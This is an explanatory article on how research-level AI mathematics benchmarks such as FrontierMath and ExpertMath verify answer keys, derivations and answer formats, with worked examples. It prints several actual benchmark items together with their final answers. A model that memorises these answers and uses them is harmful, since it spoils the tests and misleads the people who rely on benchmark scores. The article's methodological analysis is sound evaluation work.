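# Checking answers and derivations in research-level mathematics benchmarks

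## What a mathematics benchmark has to check

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The tasks in a mathematics benchmark are problems, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Deciding whether an answer is correct is easy for school arithmetic, where any teacher could supply answers that nobody would dispute. It is much harder near the research frontier, where few people can follow the problem and its author may be the only person who has ever solved it.

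"Research-level" has no agreed definition. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, judges difficulty by how long a problem takes a specialist, typically hours or days. Epoch AI's later overview, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, uses the term more narrowly. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and only Tier 4 counts as research-level. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to questions that current language models cannot answer. Its benchmark, ExpertMath, has 70 original problems by mathematics faculty and 122 variants of them. For more than half of the originals, no model tested gave a correct answer. On that definition, a problem can stop being research-level when a better model comes out. The problems in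 both benchmarks already have known answers, and the scoring depends on those answers being correct.

### One item and its parts

One ExpertMath item is short enough to follow in full. Let G be the elementary abelian group of order 9, which has two commuting generators of order 3, and let K be the field with 3 elements. The group algebra KG has one simple module S, up to isomorphism. (A module is a vector space on which the algebra acts.) The problem is to find the dimension of τ⁴(S) over K, where τ is the Auslander–Reiten translate, a standard operation in representation theory that turns one module into another.

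That text is the *statement*. The problem's expert author writes the *reference solution*. The *final answer* is the short object (here a whole number) that a model submits for scoring, and the *answer key* collects the final answers from all the reference solutions. The *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a submitted final answer, either by comparing it with the key or by testing whether it has the required properties.

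The reference solution that Son and colleagues print for this item is three sentences long. It identifies KG with the algebra K[x,y]/(x³,y³), notes that over this algebra τ amounts to taking a syzygy twice, and concludes that the task is to find the eighth syzygy of S. It describes the rest as standard algebra and gives no number. Solutions this short are normal in ExpertMath, where the expert solutions range from multi-page expositions to sketches and pointers to the literature. Son and colleagues require a compact final answer that a program can verify, but anyone who wanted to confirm the key's entry from this solution would have to finish the calculation first.

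FrontierMath has a well-documented checking procedure. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model receives the problem statement and a declared answer type, and it may run Python code while it works. It then submits a Python function named `answer()`, which takes no input and must return an object of the declared type within 30 seconds. A correct object earns 1 point, and an incorrect or missing one earns 0. Under these rules, the Auslander–Reiten item would have the answer type "integer", and the whole submission could be a function that returns one number. The model is also instructed to explain its reasoning before it submits, but only the function's output is scored.

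### Finishing the calculation

The item's answer is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the syzygies of S, which are the relations among its generators, then the relations among those relations, and so on down to the eighth level.

Let A be K[x,y]/(x³,y³), the polynomials in x and y with x³ and y³ set to zero. The nine monomials xⁱyʲ, with i and j running from 0 to 2, form a basis, so A has dimension 9. The module S has dimension 1, and both x and y act on it as zero. S needs only one generator, so A maps onto S by sending each polynomial to its constant term. The kernel of this map is the first syzygy. It consists of the polynomials with no constant term and has dimension 9 − 1 = 8. It needs two generators, x and y, so two copies of A map onto it. The kernel of that second map is the second syzygy, which is τ(S) and has dimension 18 − 8 = 10.

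To continue, one has to know how many generators each level needs. With one variable the pattern is simple: over K[x]/(x³) every syzygy of the one-dimensional module needs a single generator, and the maps alternate between multiplication by x and multiplication by x². With two variables, the chain of maps is the tensor product of two such one-variable chains. Its k-th term has one copy of A for each way of writing k as an ordered sum of two non-negative integers, and there are k + 1 ways. None of the maps has an entry with a non-zero constant term, so none of these generators is superfluous. If d(k) is the dimension of the k-th syzygy, then k + 1 copies of A map onto it, and the next syzygy takes up the difference:

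d(k + 1) = 9(k + 1) − d(k), with d(0) = 1.

Starting from k = 0, this gives 1, 8, 10, 17, 19, 26, 28, 35, 37. Four applications of τ make eight syzygies, so the answer is 37.

Applying the recurrence twice gives d(k + 2) = d(k) + 9. Each application of τ therefore adds 9 to the dimension, which again gives 1 + 4 × 9 = 37. A solver with a computer could also write the map from eight copies of A to seven copies of A as a matrix with 63 rows and 72 columns. Its rank is 35, so its null space has dimension 37.

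### Three questions inside one score

A point for this item looks like a single fact about the model. It depends on the answers to three separate questions: whether the key is right, whether the submission agrees with the key, and whether the derivation is valid. (A *derivation* is the reasoning a solver gives to reach the final answer.)

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 37, but the author stops the calculation one step early and enters 35 in the key. The checker would reject every correct answer, even if its code had no bugs. Or suppose the key correctly contains 37, but a model returns the string "37" where the checker expects an integer. A strict comparison would reject this correct answer.

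The distinction affects what a builder can repair. In January 2026, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found issues with two problems that had affected earlier scores. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could re-grade the submissions it already had. A fault in a problem's statement could not be repaired this way, because the models would have been working on a different question from the one the author intended.

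*Answer matching* scores a submission only by whether its final answer agrees with the key, so it does not test whether the derivation is valid. That requires a *derivation check*, which judges the reasoning regardless of the final answer. Son and colleagues did the two checks separately when they collected nine model-written solutions to each of their 70 original problems. Reviewers first compared the final answer with the problem author's, then read the derivation to confirm that it was valid. The second check takes far more of an expert's time, since a program could do the first.

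### Right answers, wrong answers and the reasoning behind them

A final answer and the derivation behind it can each be right or wrong, and all four combinations can arise with the Auslander–Reiten item. The cases in the table are invented for illustration and assume that the key's answer, 37, is correct.

| Final answer | Derivation | What the solver did | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | Valid | Proved the recurrence and ran it to the eighth syzygy | Accepts |
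| 37 (right) | Invalid | Claimed that each τ attaches a separate copy of A to the module, giving 1 + 4 × 9 | Accepts |
| 35 (wrong) | Valid | Derived the whole list, then submitted code that returns its eighth entry instead of its ninth | Rejects |
| 19 (wrong) | Invalid | Took τ to be one syzygy instead of two, and stopped at the fourth | Rejects |

The solver who attaches copies of A has made a serious error. S is indecomposable, meaning that it does not split into smaller modules, and τ preserves this property for modules like S. So τ⁴(S) cannot be S with four copies of A alongside. But the false claim adds 9 to the dimension at each step, as the correct calculation does, so it gives the right dimension for every power of τ. Asking for the dimension of τ⁵(S) instead would not expose the error, because both methods give 46. A question about the module's structure would expose it, and so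 would having a mathematician read the derivation.

The submission of 35 has a different kind of fault. A valid derivation cannot prove a false number, so when a wrong final answer sits beside sound reasoning, the slip usually lies somewhere between the two, in copying or in code. (Or the key is wrong, and the answer was right all along.)

A *false accept* passes a response that should fail, and a *false reject* fails one that should pass. Which responses should pass depends on what the builder means to test. If the benchmark is meant to measure only how often models reach correct final answers, the checker is right to accept 37 from the solver with the invalid derivation. If it is meant to measure whether models can do the mathematics, accepting that 37 is a false accept, and rejecting the 35 that follows a complete derivation is arguably a false reject. An error in the key is an error in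 either case. If the key listed 35, the checker would reject both submissions of 37 and accept the 35 caused by the coding slip.

### From school problems to near-saturation

Early answer sets for language models drew on school mathematics. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems and MATH of competition problems, and by November 2024 the top models scored above 90% on both. FrontierMath came out that month, and none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of it. By October 2025 models had together solved 57% of its problems at least once, according to a post listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A single model, GPT-5.4 Pro, later scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch released a corrected version of the problems in June 2026, so later scores are not exactly comparable with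 earlier ones, but they are clearly higher. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra then scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Before those last results, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared that the usual benchmarks, made of text-only, easily graded tasks that an expert can do in several hours, were obsolete. Some newer tests still use mathematics problems but check the work differently. The 68 problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) were all open in August 2026, and a model has to submit its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step. In First Proof (2026),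 expert reviewers grade written solutions.

The rise in scores also changes which checking errors matter. Let p be the share of problems on which a model's response deserves to pass. Let r be the rate at which the checker rejects responses that deserve to pass, and a the rate at which it accepts responses that deserve to fail. The reported score is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

For a weak model, most of the error in the score comes from false accepts. With p at 1%, a at 1% and no false rejects, the reported score is just under 2%, and about half of it is spurious. A very strong model gives few responses that should fail, so false accepts have little effect and false rejects matter more. With p at 100% and r at 2%, the score is 98%, and the whole shortfall comes from the checking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* counts 43 problems in the corrected version of Tier 4. On a set that small,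 a single wrong entry in the key would lower a perfect solver's score by a little over two points, which is about how far GPT-6 Astra fell short of 100%.

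## Commissioning the problem and its expert solution

Benchmark builders commission unpublished problems from mathematicians, test current models on them, collect a reference solution for each, have another expert review it, and decide who may see the result.

### Authors and fees

For ExpertMath, Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each package of a main problem, its variants and a reference solution to each. The 70 packages cost roughly $42,000, or about $220 for each of the 192 problems. A variant changes the problem's statement but keeps its central idea, and it had to be straightforward for a solver who understood the original. The team allowed at most two variants per problem because more tended to be redundant.

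Other builders have paid far more for a single problem. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 439 problems that a partly overlapping team built for a South Korean government competition between AI developers. The call for contributors, Nova-Math's *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, offered $36 for an easy school-level problem and $3,623 for a "Challenge" problem at graduate research level. Writing a Challenge problem often took a day or more. For Tier 4 of FrontierMath, authors could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

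Fees like these reward problems that models fail to solve, and this affects what authors write. Soohak's contributors told Son and colleagues that original contest-style problems were slow to write and seldom earned the top fee, so building questions from research papers was a more reliable way to earn it. But a model's failure isn't evidence that the author's answer is right, so the benchmark builder has to check the answer separately.

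### Unpublished problems, and models that try them first

A problem must be unpublished so that a model cannot find its answer online or reproduce it from its training data, but the methods needed to solve it may well be published. FrontierMath's rules permit web search because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems are not public and looking up mathematics papers is legitimate.

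Problem authors mostly start from their own research. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) asked contributors for problems they had met in their work, which had routinely taken them weeks to solve. Some Soohak authors used what they called folklore, meaning consequences of standard facts that a professional could work out but that nobody has written up as a theorem. Others drew on specialised papers. One recalled that in an earlier 2025 project, a single paper could be enough for a hard problem. As models got better at searching the literature, authors increasingly had to combine several papers.

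The builder then tests the problem on models. A problem submitted through the Soohak team's own system qualified for the Challenge set only if every large open model on a panel that included gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve it. Epoch AI finished its Tier 4 collection at a weekend meeting in Berkeley in 2025. It asked participants to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research, and then work with colleagues from nearby fields to make it harder for AI. Scientific American reported that thirty mathematicians worked for two days and produced ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level open question, and the model solved it in about ten minutes.

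Trying a problem on a model can also leak it. Nova-Math told contributors not to enter their questions into AI chat models, and gave them a separate tool for testing difficulty. The Tier 4 authors signed a non-disclosure agreement that required them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn from it.

Screening also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose that 100 problems arrive, 5 of them with a wrong final answer, and that the models solve 55 of the 95 sound ones. The builder discards those 55 as too easy. All 5 faulty problems remain, since a model could match a wrong answer only by making a mistake that led to the same answer. The share of wrong answers therefore rises from 5% to 11% (5 of 45), and stronger models would raise it further.

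Reviewers can find errors in reference answers by reading the model solutions that were marked wrong. Two members of the Soohak team read these solutions and asked a problem's author for clarification when a model's solution looked coherent but conflicted with the author's. They dropped the problem if the author didn't reply. Son and colleagues corrected 87 submissions to Soohak this way. The method works only when some model produces a plausible solution, so it helps least with the hardest problems.

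### How much a reference solution has to contain

Soohak required a complete solution and an explicit line stating the final answer with each problem. ExpertMath accepted a sketch, as with the Auslander–Reiten item. Two other ExpertMath solutions make it easier to judge how much detail an auditor needs. In one, a small slip in a formula would change the answer, and in the other, the answer is right but the argument for it has a gap.

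The Grassmannian Gr(n, 2n) is the space of all n-dimensional subspaces of a complex vector space of dimension 2n. Given a symplectic form (a non-degenerate antisymmetric pairing of vectors), every such subspace has an orthogonal complement, also of dimension n. Sending each subspace to its complement maps the Grassmannian to itself. This map acts on the degree-m part of the Grassmannian's coordinate ring, a finite-dimensional vector space. The problem asks for the trace of that action when n = 3 and m = 2. The reference solution gives 35 and derives it in two ways.

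One way uses a known formula. The trace equals the number of symmetric plane partitions, which here are n × n grids of whole numbers from 0 to m that never increase along a row or down a column and are symmetric about the diagonal. Their number is a product of two parts:

- the product of (2i + m − 1)/(2i − 1) over i from 1 to n
- the product of (i + j + m − 1)/(i + j − 1) over pairs i < j, with both between 1 and n.

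For n = 3 and m = 2, the first part is 3 × 5/3 × 7/5 = 7. The pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) contribute 2 × 5/3 × 3/2 = 5. The result is 7 × 5 = 35.

A machine-extracted copy of the paper prints the second product over i ≤ j. The extraction may have introduced this error, so it isn't evidence of a mistake in the original paper, but it shows that one wrong symbol can change the answer. Setting i = j in the second fraction gives (2i + m − 1)/(2i − 1), which is the same as the first fraction. Including those terms therefore multiplies by 7 a second time and changes the answer to 245.

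An auditor could catch this error by looking up the formula. The MaRDI portal's *Formula:8632* reproduces a more general version from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, with the second product restricted to unequal indices. Testing the smallest case, n = 1, is even quicker. The grid then has one cell, which can hold any number from 0 to m, so there are m + 1 grids. The correct formula gives this count, but the version with i ≤ j gives (m + 1)².

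The solution's other method doesn't use the formula. The degree-2 part of the coordinate ring has a basis indexed by tableaux, which are arrays of three rows and two columns, filled with numbers from 1 to 6, that increase strictly down each column and never decrease along a row. The map permutes this basis, so its trace is the number of tableaux it leaves unchanged. It acts on each column by replacing every entry i with 7 − i and then taking the three numbers from 1 to 6 that are missing from the result. A column is unchanged exactly when it contains one number from each of the pairs {1,6}, {2,5} and {3,4}, so there are 2³ = 8 such columns.

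The reference solution ends there with the claim that a direct count gives 35. One can do the count by taking each column in turn as the left one and finding the columns that can stand to its right, which are those where no entry is smaller than the entry to its left.

| Left column | Possible right columns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | All eight | 8 |
| 124 | All except 123 | 7 |
| 135 | 135, 145, 236, 246, 356, 456 | 6 |
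| 145 | 145, 246, 356, 456 | 4 |
| 236 | 236, 246, 356, 456 | 4 |
| 246 | 246, 356, 456 | 3 |
| 356 | 356, 456 | 2 |
| 456 | 456 | 1 |

The total is 35. Even an auditor who skipped the count could rule out 245, because eight columns form only 64 ordered pairs.

### A right answer with a missing step

The other solution concerns the group PGL₂, the invertible 2 × 2 matrices up to scaling. The problem is stated in the language of Deligne–Lusztig theory, which constructs representations of finite groups from geometry, but its special case reduces to a simpler counting question. The setting is the ring of integers of a local field modulo tʳ, where t is a uniformizer (an element that generates the maximal ideal). PGL₂ permutes the finitely many points of the projective line over this finite ring, so it also acts on the space Vᵣ of complex functions on those points. The task is to count the distinct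 irreducible representations, those that cannot be broken down further, that appear in Vᵣ.

The reference solution computes the inner product ⟨Vᵣ, Vᵣ⟩, which counts the independent linear maps from Vᵣ to itself that commute with the group action. Here it equals the number of orbits of the group on ordered pairs of points. Two pairs are in the same orbit exactly when the highest power of t modulo which the two points agree is the same for both pairs. That power ranges from t⁰ to tʳ, so there are r + 1 orbits, which is the solution's answer.

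But if the irreducible representations in Vᵣ appear m₁, m₂, … times, the inner product is m₁² + m₂² + …, while the answer to the problem is the number of distinct irreducible representations. The two numbers agree only if none repeats. For r up to 3, none can repeat, because the trivial representation appears exactly once and the other squares add up to at most 3, which is less than 2². At r = 4 the inner product is 5, which could be 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 or 1 + 2². The answer would be five in the first case and two in the second, and the solution as written does not rule out the second.

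The missing step is short. Reducing a point modulo tʳ⁻¹ turns every function on the smaller projective line into a function on the larger one, so Vᵣ contains a copy of Vᵣ₋₁. Call the complementary part W, so that Vᵣ = Vᵣ₋₁ ⊕ W. Expanding the inner product gives

⟨Vᵣ, Vᵣ⟩ = ⟨Vᵣ₋₁, Vᵣ₋₁⟩ + 2⟨Vᵣ₋₁, W⟩ + ⟨W, W⟩.

The left side is r + 1 and the first term on the right is r, so the last two terms add up to 1. The larger line has more points, so W is not zero and ⟨W, W⟩ is at least 1. Therefore ⟨W, W⟩ = 1 and ⟨Vᵣ₋₁, W⟩ = 0, which means that W is irreducible and does not already occur in Vᵣ₋₁. There are two different irreducible representations at r = 1, and each further level adds another, so there are r + 1 at level r.

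The author, a specialist, may have thought this too obvious to write down. An auditor from a neighbouring field would have to notice the gap, work out whether it matters and fill it, which could take longer than reading the rest of the solution. A third ExpertMath solution depends on 16 of the 124 circuits of a hyperplane arrangement generating a certain ideal. It includes that claim but omits the computation behind it.

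A reference solution can be short, but it has to state the final answer, give any formula it uses along with the range over which it runs, and show that the quantity it computes is the one the problem asks for. If a computer did part of the work, the auditor needs the code. A small test case or a second method takes the author only a few lines and, as the Grassmannian example shows, can expose an error that is hard to see in the formula.

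### Reviewing the problem and solving it again

Another expert can read the author's solution or solve the problem independently, and these checks catch different errors. A reader could notice the gap in the PGL₂ argument, but someone who solved that problem independently would get r + 1 and confirm the key without finding the gap. In the Grassmannian problem, a reader might overlook the i ≤ j, while a second solver who counted tableaux would get 35 and question the author's 245.

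Expert mathematicians peer-reviewed each FrontierMath problem, verifying its correctness, looking for ambiguities and assessing its difficulty rating. Besiroglu and colleagues arranged second reviews for a random subsample, which revealed further errors.

Riemann-Bench, from the company Surge AI, has only 25 problems but a stricter procedure. Two experts in the relevant field work on each problem independently, without the author's solution, and each must reach the correct answer before confirming it. They also check for ambiguity, missing conditions and unsuitable difficulty. Garre and colleagues revised or excluded problems that failed. They call the protocol double-blind, though the blinding they describe consists of withholding the author's solution from the verifiers.

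This is the strongest check of an answer key that any of these builders describe, but it takes many hours of expert work. One expert estimated that the sample problem in the Riemann-Bench paper would take 40 to 50 hours to solve from scratch. If the other problems are similar, two solutions to each of the 25 would take 2,000 to 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Soohak's Challenge set has 340 problems, and Son and colleagues did not attempt full cross-validation because independent solutions at that level were often "prohibitively difficult" to obtain.

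They used models as substitute solvers instead. If a model's answer agreed with that of the problem's author, they counted this as support for the answer key. If it did not, the author received the model's response and had to solve the problem again after a delay. This check is much weaker than a blind second solution, since the author has already committed to one answer and has now seen another. For 112 of the Challenge problems, bought from the ScienceBench collection, at least one model had already found a matching solution, and checkers there confirmed that the model and the contributor had relied on the same core ideas. Other ScienceBench contributors could also try the questions without seeing the solutions and leave comments, which led to several revisions.

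Even two blind solutions are good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose an author gets an answer wrong and each verifier has a 5% chance of arriving at the same wrong value. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm it about once in 400 cases. If both look up the same misprinted formula and it gives the author's wrong value, both will confirm it. Asking one of them to use a different method would protect against this better than adding a third verifier who uses the same reference book.

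### Who may see the solutions

A benchmark loses its value if the models being tested have learned the answers. ExpertMath's expert-written problems were under embargo until after July 2026, apart from a few in the paper. Contributors to Soohak transferred all rights in their problems and solutions to the project, and only two reviewers could see a submission before its contributor agreed to include it. Riemann-Bench is entirely private, and developers have to submit their models to a controlled evaluation service. These measures don't hide a problem's statement from a developer whose model runs on its own servers, because the model has to read the problem to answer it, but the benchmark's builder can keep the answer key private.

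According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. It has access to all the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more systematic and transparent with them.

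Epoch AI reported that by the time of GPT-5.4's evaluation, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20. Those 20 held-out problems were better protected than the 53 in the lower tiers, because OpenAI had the statements of the 53 and could in principle have had someone solve them.

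If access to solutions had inflated a model's score, the model should do worse on the held-out problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. But on Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. It also reported that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and that five of those were held out. The Tier 4 results are fairly good evidence that the scores there did not depend on leaked answers. Tiers 1 to 3 are harder to judge, because with only 53 held-out problems, a real ten-point advantage would be hard to distinguish from chance.

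By contrast, Epoch AI fully owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, its later collection of unsolved problems, and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Anyone may buy access, although OpenAI was the only customer when Epoch described the scheme. There is no answer key to leak, because nobody knew the answers when Epoch chose the problems.

Keeping an answer key private also excludes the people most likely to find mistakes in it. Son and colleagues printed the PGL₂ solution in their appendix, so anyone with the right training can find the gap in it. Only the author, the reviewers and others with the owner's permission can check the solution to a private problem.

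## Choosing a form for the final answer

One piece of mathematics can lead to several kinds of final answer. For example, the equation x² − 61y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers. The smallest is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. If ε = 1,766,319,049 + 226,153,980√61, the k-th solution has x = (εᵏ + ε⁻ᵏ)/2. A problem's author could ask whether there are infinitely many solutions, what the smallest one is, or what formula gives the k-th value of x. The choice affects how a program checks the answer and how a solver might reach it without knowing the theory.

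| Form | A question about the equation | What the checker does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | What is x in the smallest solution? | Compares two whole numbers | Solvers can guess small values and may find large ones by search |
| Closed-form expression | Give a formula for x in the k-th solution | Decides whether two formulas are equal | Solvers can fit a formula to computed values |
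| Tuple or matrix | Give the smallest solution as a pair (x, y) | Compares entry by entry | A right answer may use another order or basis |
| Constructed object | Find any solution | Substitutes it into the equation | The test may be weaker than the question |

Besiroglu and colleagues list whole numbers, matrices and symbolic expressions in the Python library SymPy as answer forms for FrontierMath. In one of their published sample problems, the solver constructs a polynomial of degree 19 and gives its value at 19, a whole number, as the final answer.

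Whole numbers are the simplest answers to compare, but they allow no partial credit, so a near miss scores the same as a failure at the first step. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki analysed eleven attempts at a Tier 4 problem he had written, whose answer is a large integer reached in seven steps. Only one attempt produced the integer, although the eleven together covered most of the solution. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a success rate of 1 in 11 would mean that the solver got each step right about 71% of the time.

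One formula can cover infinitely many cases, but solvers can write it in different ways. Here ε equals ((39 + 5√61)/2)⁶, so a correct submission might contain neither the ten-digit nor the nine-digit number in the key. The author can avoid this by asking for the formula's value at one particular k, which makes the answer an integer again.

A pair is no harder to guess than a single number here, because anyone who has x can calculate y from the equation. If the answer is the matrix of a linear map, it depends on the basis, so the author has to specify a basis or ask for something that is the same in every basis, such as the trace in the Grassmannian problem.

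If a question asks for a constructed object, the checker may not need an answer key. For example, the checker can test a pair of numbers that is supposed to satisfy an equation by substituting it. But if the question asks for the smallest solution, substitution cannot confirm that no smaller one exists, so the checker needs a key. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, every problem in its collection of open problems asks for something that a program can test without a key. Some of the tests accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. For example, a program that factors certain very large integers quickly enough would pass, because experts believe that this would take a mathematical breakthrough. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on Epoch AI's editorial board, warned that some tests may measure something weaker than the problem asks.

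### Turning a theorem into a question

Someone writing an original problem can plan the form of its answer in advance, but someone building a benchmark from published theorems has to find ones that already contain a suitable answer. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) automated this search with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which selected theorems from research papers and rewrote them as questions.

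A theorem's assumptions go into the question, and its conclusion becomes the answer. For example, one theorem gives the number of triangles (sets of three nodes that are all joined to one another) in the Peisert graph, a network whose q nodes are the elements of a finite field, as q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. The question specifies which values q can take and asks for the number of triangles in terms of q.

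Their instructions to the model also cover less convenient theorems:

- If a property holds exactly when some quantity has a particular value, ask for the value. A theorem about when a certain automorphism can be lifted becomes a question about a parameter α, with the answer ±i.
- If a condition leads to a numerical result, ask for the result. Asking for the condition would be unsafe, because other conditions might lead to the same result.
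- If two complicated expressions are equal, ask for their difference. The answer is 0.
- If an equation has exactly one solution and the theorem does not give it, ask how many solutions there are. The answer is 1.

The last two rules produce a single exact answer, but a solver could often guess it from the wording. Zhang and colleagues had a model discard questions that were trivial or easy to guess, which removed 121 of the 401 questions in one batch.

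They exclude bounds altogether. In one theorem they rejected, a constant Γ is below 1/2 for every uniformly convex Banach space. The answer "below 1" would be correct but less precise, while "below 0.4" would be a stronger claim that someone would have to prove or refute. Asymptotic statements have a similar problem, since anything that grows no faster than n² also grows no faster than n³. They also exclude theorems that only assert that some object exists, because different solvers could give different valid objects, and theorems like "P ≠ NP", where the statement is short and all the difficulty is in the proof.

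These rules exclude nearly all theorems. In the same batch, the model found 407 suitable theorems among 14,747, and these yielded 280 usable questions, about 2% of the original number.

Rewriting can also change the mathematics. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a theorem about permutations of the numbers 1 to n in which no three entries increase from left to right. The permutations must also be centrosymmetric, meaning that the first and last entries add up to n + 1, as do the second and second-last, and so on. The theorem counts only the *shallow* permutations of this kind, and for even n there are n²/4 + 1 of them. The question printed in their introduction omits the word "shallow". This makes no difference at n = 2, but at n = 4 the formula gives 5, while six permutations meet the question's conditions: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321.

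A permutation is shallow if the total distance of its entries from their sorted positions equals the number of pairs in the wrong order plus the fewest swaps that would sort it. For 3412 the distance is 8, but 4 pairs are in the wrong order and sorting takes 2 swaps, which add up to 6. It is therefore not shallow, and it is the one permutation the theorem leaves out. Models also receive the text of the paper up to the theorem, which might alert them that the word "shallow" is missing from the question. Even so, a model that correctly answered the question as printed would be marked wrong.

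After a human review of the finished questions, Zhang and colleagues removed 35 drawn from mathematics papers (5.2%) and 9 from computer science papers (7.5%) that had passed the automatic filters but did not have a unique answer.

### How easily a solver could guess

*Guess resistance* is how unlikely a solver is to reach the right final answer without doing the mathematics. Besiroglu and colleagues aimed to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1% on every FrontierMath problem. They used large numbers and complicated objects as answers, and asked reviewers to look for shortcuts.

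If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, a solver who guesses once at each of 300 problems will solve 3 on average. With eight independent guesses per problem, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so the expected number of problems solved rises to about 23.

| Chance that one guess is right | Expected hits, one guess at each of 300 problems | Expected problems with at least one hit in eight guesses |
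|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 3 | 23 |
| 1 in 3 | 100 | 288 |
| 1 in 2 | 150 | 299 |

The last column matters only if the builder counts a problem as solved after any successful attempt. If the builder averages the eight attempts, the expected score from guessing stays at 1%. Totals pooled over many models and runs, such as FrontierMath's 57% in October 2025, are the most vulnerable to guessing. A hundred independent guesses per problem, each with a 1% chance of being right, would solve about 63% of the problems. The actual share would be lower, because 1% is FrontierMath's upper limit on the chance of a correct guess and repeated attempts by the same model often end in the same wrong answer.

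Small numbers are the easiest answers to get right with bad reasoning. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes ten attempts at an olympiad problem about how many tries a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. The answer is 3. The model answered 3 four times, with completely wrong reasoning. The problem had been public for some time, so the model may have remembered the answer.

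ExpertMath has one item that is easy to guess and another that is very hard. The easy one is the hyperplane problem whose reference solution omits a computation. It concerns the D₄ arrangement, twelve hyperplanes in four-dimensional space. Recording which side of each hyperplane a point lies on gives twelve variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and the polynomial relations among them form the Varchenko–Gelfand ideal. The task is to find the smallest d for which the relations of degree at most d generate all the rest. The solution printed by Son and colleagues first shows that d is 2, 3 or 4. A solver who stopped there and picked one at random would have one chance in three of being right, and three attempts would cover every possibility. (The answer is 2.)

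Asking for a larger number would not necessarily help. The hyperplanes divide the space into 192 regions, which correspond to 192 of the 4,096 possible patterns of zeros and ones. The answer is 2 because the relations of degree 2 already rule out all the other patterns. If the author instead asked how many patterns satisfy the degree-2 relations, the answer would be 192. That looks much harder to guess, but a solver who knew the number of regions and assumed that d = 2 would get it immediately. The hard part is determining whether the degree-2 relations are enough, which is a yes-or-no question whatever form the answer takes.

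The other item concerns the Coxeter group D₈, a symmetry group with 5,160,960 elements. The answer, 11,504, is the size of a special set of elements, each of which is its own inverse. The group has 17,040 elements that are their own inverses, so a solver who knew only this would have about one chance in 17,000 of guessing the answer. The solver could still look the number up or compute it with suitable software.

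### Large answers found without a proof

A large answer does not stop a solver from computing small cases and extending the pattern. The answer to the Auslander–Reiten item is 37. Replacing τ⁴ with τ¹²³⁴⁵⁶ would change it to 1,111,105, which is too large to guess. But a solver could still use a computer to find the dimensions for the first three powers, 10, 19 and 28, by linear algebra, notice that they increase by 9, and calculate the answer from that pattern.

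Solvers can find a closed form in the same way. For the Peisert graph, they could count triangles by computer at q = 9, 49, 81 and 121, getting 6, 2,156, 10,260 and 35,090. The number of sets of three nodes grows like q³, so a cubic polynomial is a natural guess, and the cubic through these four points is the correct formula. A fifth count, 963,870 at q = 361, also fits the formula. Solvers would then have strong evidence for it, but they wouldn't know why it holds for every q.

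Numerical search works for single constants too. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 1.644934, and a program that tries simple multiples of powers of π will soon find π²/6. If the sum and π²/6 agree to 50 digits, a coincidence is practically impossible, though the agreement doesn't prove that they are equal.

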